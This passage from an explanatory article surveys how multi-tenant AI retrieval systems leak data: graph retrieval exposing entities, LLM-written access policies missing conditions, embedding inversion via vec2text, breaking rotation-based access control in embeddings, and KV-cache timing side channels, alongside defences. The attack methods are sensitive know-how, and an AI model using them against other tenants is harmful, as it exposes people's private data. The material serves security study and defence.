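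In Thornton's graphs every leak was exactly two steps from the starting point, so a one-step limit would have stopped them all, but such a limit isn't a general fix. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a retrieval system built on PostgreSQL, warns that a single step can cross into another partition of a database if the system restricts only the search. The leaked facts look just like the user's own.

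Thornton also changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random and still found no leaks. But most of the protection came from the tenant labels, which stayed correct. Inside a company, wrong sensitivity labels can expose documents, because a restricted document labelled as public would pass any check that relies on the label.

A graph can also expose facts without the documents they came from. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that these systems leaked less of the source text but more of the entities and the relationships between them. In one test on healthcare data, an attacker who asked for a list of everything retrieved got 72.8% of the relationships. If the graph records that Kim is on sick leave, an attacker could learn this even when the original ticket is protected.

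### Permissions inferred from language

Companies often state their access rules in ordinary sentences, and a language model can turn those into rules for software. If the model gets one wrong, the permission system will enforce the wrong rule every time.

When language models make mistakes in writing access policies, the policies often grant too much access. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), 60% of the baseline policies that should have depended on who owned a record lacked the ownership condition, and 44% of those that should have depended on a record's status lacked the status condition. Without the ownership condition, a rule that employees may edit their own records would become a rule that employees may edit any record. Models also often left out the active part of a rule meant to deny access, so the resulting policy passed the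 software's automatic checks but blocked nothing.

Small changes in wording can also change the access rule a model writes. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested two versions of a helpdesk request to give an employee access to a server from his own PC. GPT-4.1 wrote the correct rule in 99 of 100 runs when the request mentioned the PC. When the request only implied it, accuracy fell to 38%, and in 60% of runs the model left out the restriction to that device.

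Review can catch many of these errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found 31 errors in rules extracted from 714 sentences. Fixed checks and a second model sent 75 sentences to human reviewers, including 26 of the 31 errors. Adding another model as a judge left four errors undetected. Even four might be too many for a payroll system, but people would have to read only about a tenth of the sentences to find the other 27.

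A model can also decide each access request as it comes, using a user's stated preferences. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions, along with short statements of what users wanted. The models agreed with the majority's choice on up to 86% of tasks, but with some individuals only 27% of the time. When a user and the model disagreed, the user later preferred the model's choice 49% of the time.

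Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to trick the model. That assumption is not safe for a shared assistant. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests accepting only confident predictions and referring the rest to the user. However, an injection may well make a model confident in a wrong prediction.

### Text recovered from embeddings

The remaining leaks happen in layers of the system below the permission check, and none of them needs an injection. The first involves embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system stores to represent documents. An attacker who copies them can often recover the text, though some companies consider them safe to keep because a person can't read them.

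*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text from its embedding. The program then computes the guess's embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the guess, up to five times. The attacker needs the stored embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding model on new text, which any customer of a commercial provider can do.

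With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. With Mistral's model, it recovered 31.6% and 18.5%, respectively. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and Elaasar and Lopes say repetitive phrasing may have made the health requests easier to recover. Longer tickets would probably be harder to recover. The 2023 study that introduced vec2text recovered 92% of its test passages in its best setting, but on different data, so the figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer. An attacker doesn't always need an exact match, since a slightly garbled sentence can still reveal a diagnosis.

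Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs only the ability to query the victim's embedding model, without any training on texts paired with their embeddings.

Deleting a document may not stop an attacker from recovering its text. Liu and colleagues report that some indexes only mark an embedding as deleted, so the text stays recoverable until someone rebuilds the index. They also describe a defence that encrypts embeddings while keeping them searchable. It cut a score for the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12.

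### Access control built into the embeddings

Another approach builds the permissions into the embeddings. Search software typically compares embeddings by the angle between them, and rotating two embeddings the same way leaves that angle unchanged. A trusted server can therefore give each access policy its own secret rotation. A query rotated for payroll will match payroll documents but normally not documents with a different rotation.

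Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, call this geometric access control. Some versions also attach a marker to each embedding. Let e be an embedding of length 1, R the rotation for policy p, a the policy's marker and M the marker's strength. The server stores

v = [R e ; M a]

scaled back to length 1. The markers for different policies are at right angles, so they add M² to the similarity of two items under the same policy and nothing otherwise. Before scaling, the similarity is at least M² − 1 within a policy and at most 1 across policies. Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one if M² − 1 > 1, that is, if M² > 2.

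In tests with nine policies, every query returned at least one forbidden document without the separation, and none did with it. But an attacker who had 200 to 400 original embeddings paired with their protected versions could undo the protection well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the design, the attacker could also forge queries for a policy they had no right to use.

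To get these pairs, the attacker needs help from the company that runs the database, and forging queries also requires bypassing the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues present this as a test of what protection remains against a very strong attacker. They know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested.

Even without any pairs, the database company can sort the protected embeddings by policy almost perfectly, because each policy's transformation leaves a recognisable pattern. At North, it could see which documents share a policy and how many there are, but not their contents. This is a weakness in a method meant for databases that the customer doesn't trust.

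### Timing another tenant's requests

Tenants who never share a document may still share the hardware that runs the model. To save time, the software caches its calculations for text it has recently processed. If a new request begins with the same text, the model starts its answer sooner, and a user at South can measure the delay to find out whether someone else recently sent that text.

The difference is easy to measure. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a model on a request with 2,119 tokens of shared text. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. Addagada also summarises three published attacks. One identified which prompt a victim had used from a list of known prompts, with 99 to 100% success. Another rebuilt prompts token by token. A third filled in the unknown parts of a standard form and recovered the name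 of a disease 62% of the time.

Some newer software reuses calculations only in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about a block would have to search about 10⁸³ possibilities, so rebuilding free text this way is impractical. But a business product often puts requests into a fixed template that any customer can learn. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, the attacker has at most 10⁸ possibilities to search. Addagada points out that checking whether someone recently asked about one particular account takes a single request.

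*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of these leaks depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware.

The simplest defence is to mix a secret value for each tenant into the cache's index, so that one tenant's request never matches another's. But this also stops tenants from sharing cached text that is harmless, such as the vendor's instructions. Addagada proposes adding the secret only where private text begins, and estimates that this would keep about 93% of the time that caching saves when the shared instructions are long. The estimate is calculated from measured times, and the defence has been tested only in simulation.

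A secret value doesn't protect a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for similar questions. Two similar questions are still similar whatever secret the software adds, so each tenant needs a separate index. If tenants share an index without a permission check, South might even receive an answer written for North.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) try to hide the timing while keeping the shared cache. Their software counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive text. Once the count passes a limit, it delays the answers so that they appear uncached. This reduced three published attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. The alternative, separating the caches, made ordinary users wait about 45% longer for the first token on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load.

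Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the first few guesses can still reveal something. This matters little if the attacker wants to rebuild a long document. But a user at South may need only one guess to learn whether North's payroll team has just looked up a particular employee, and that guess would come well before the delay begins.
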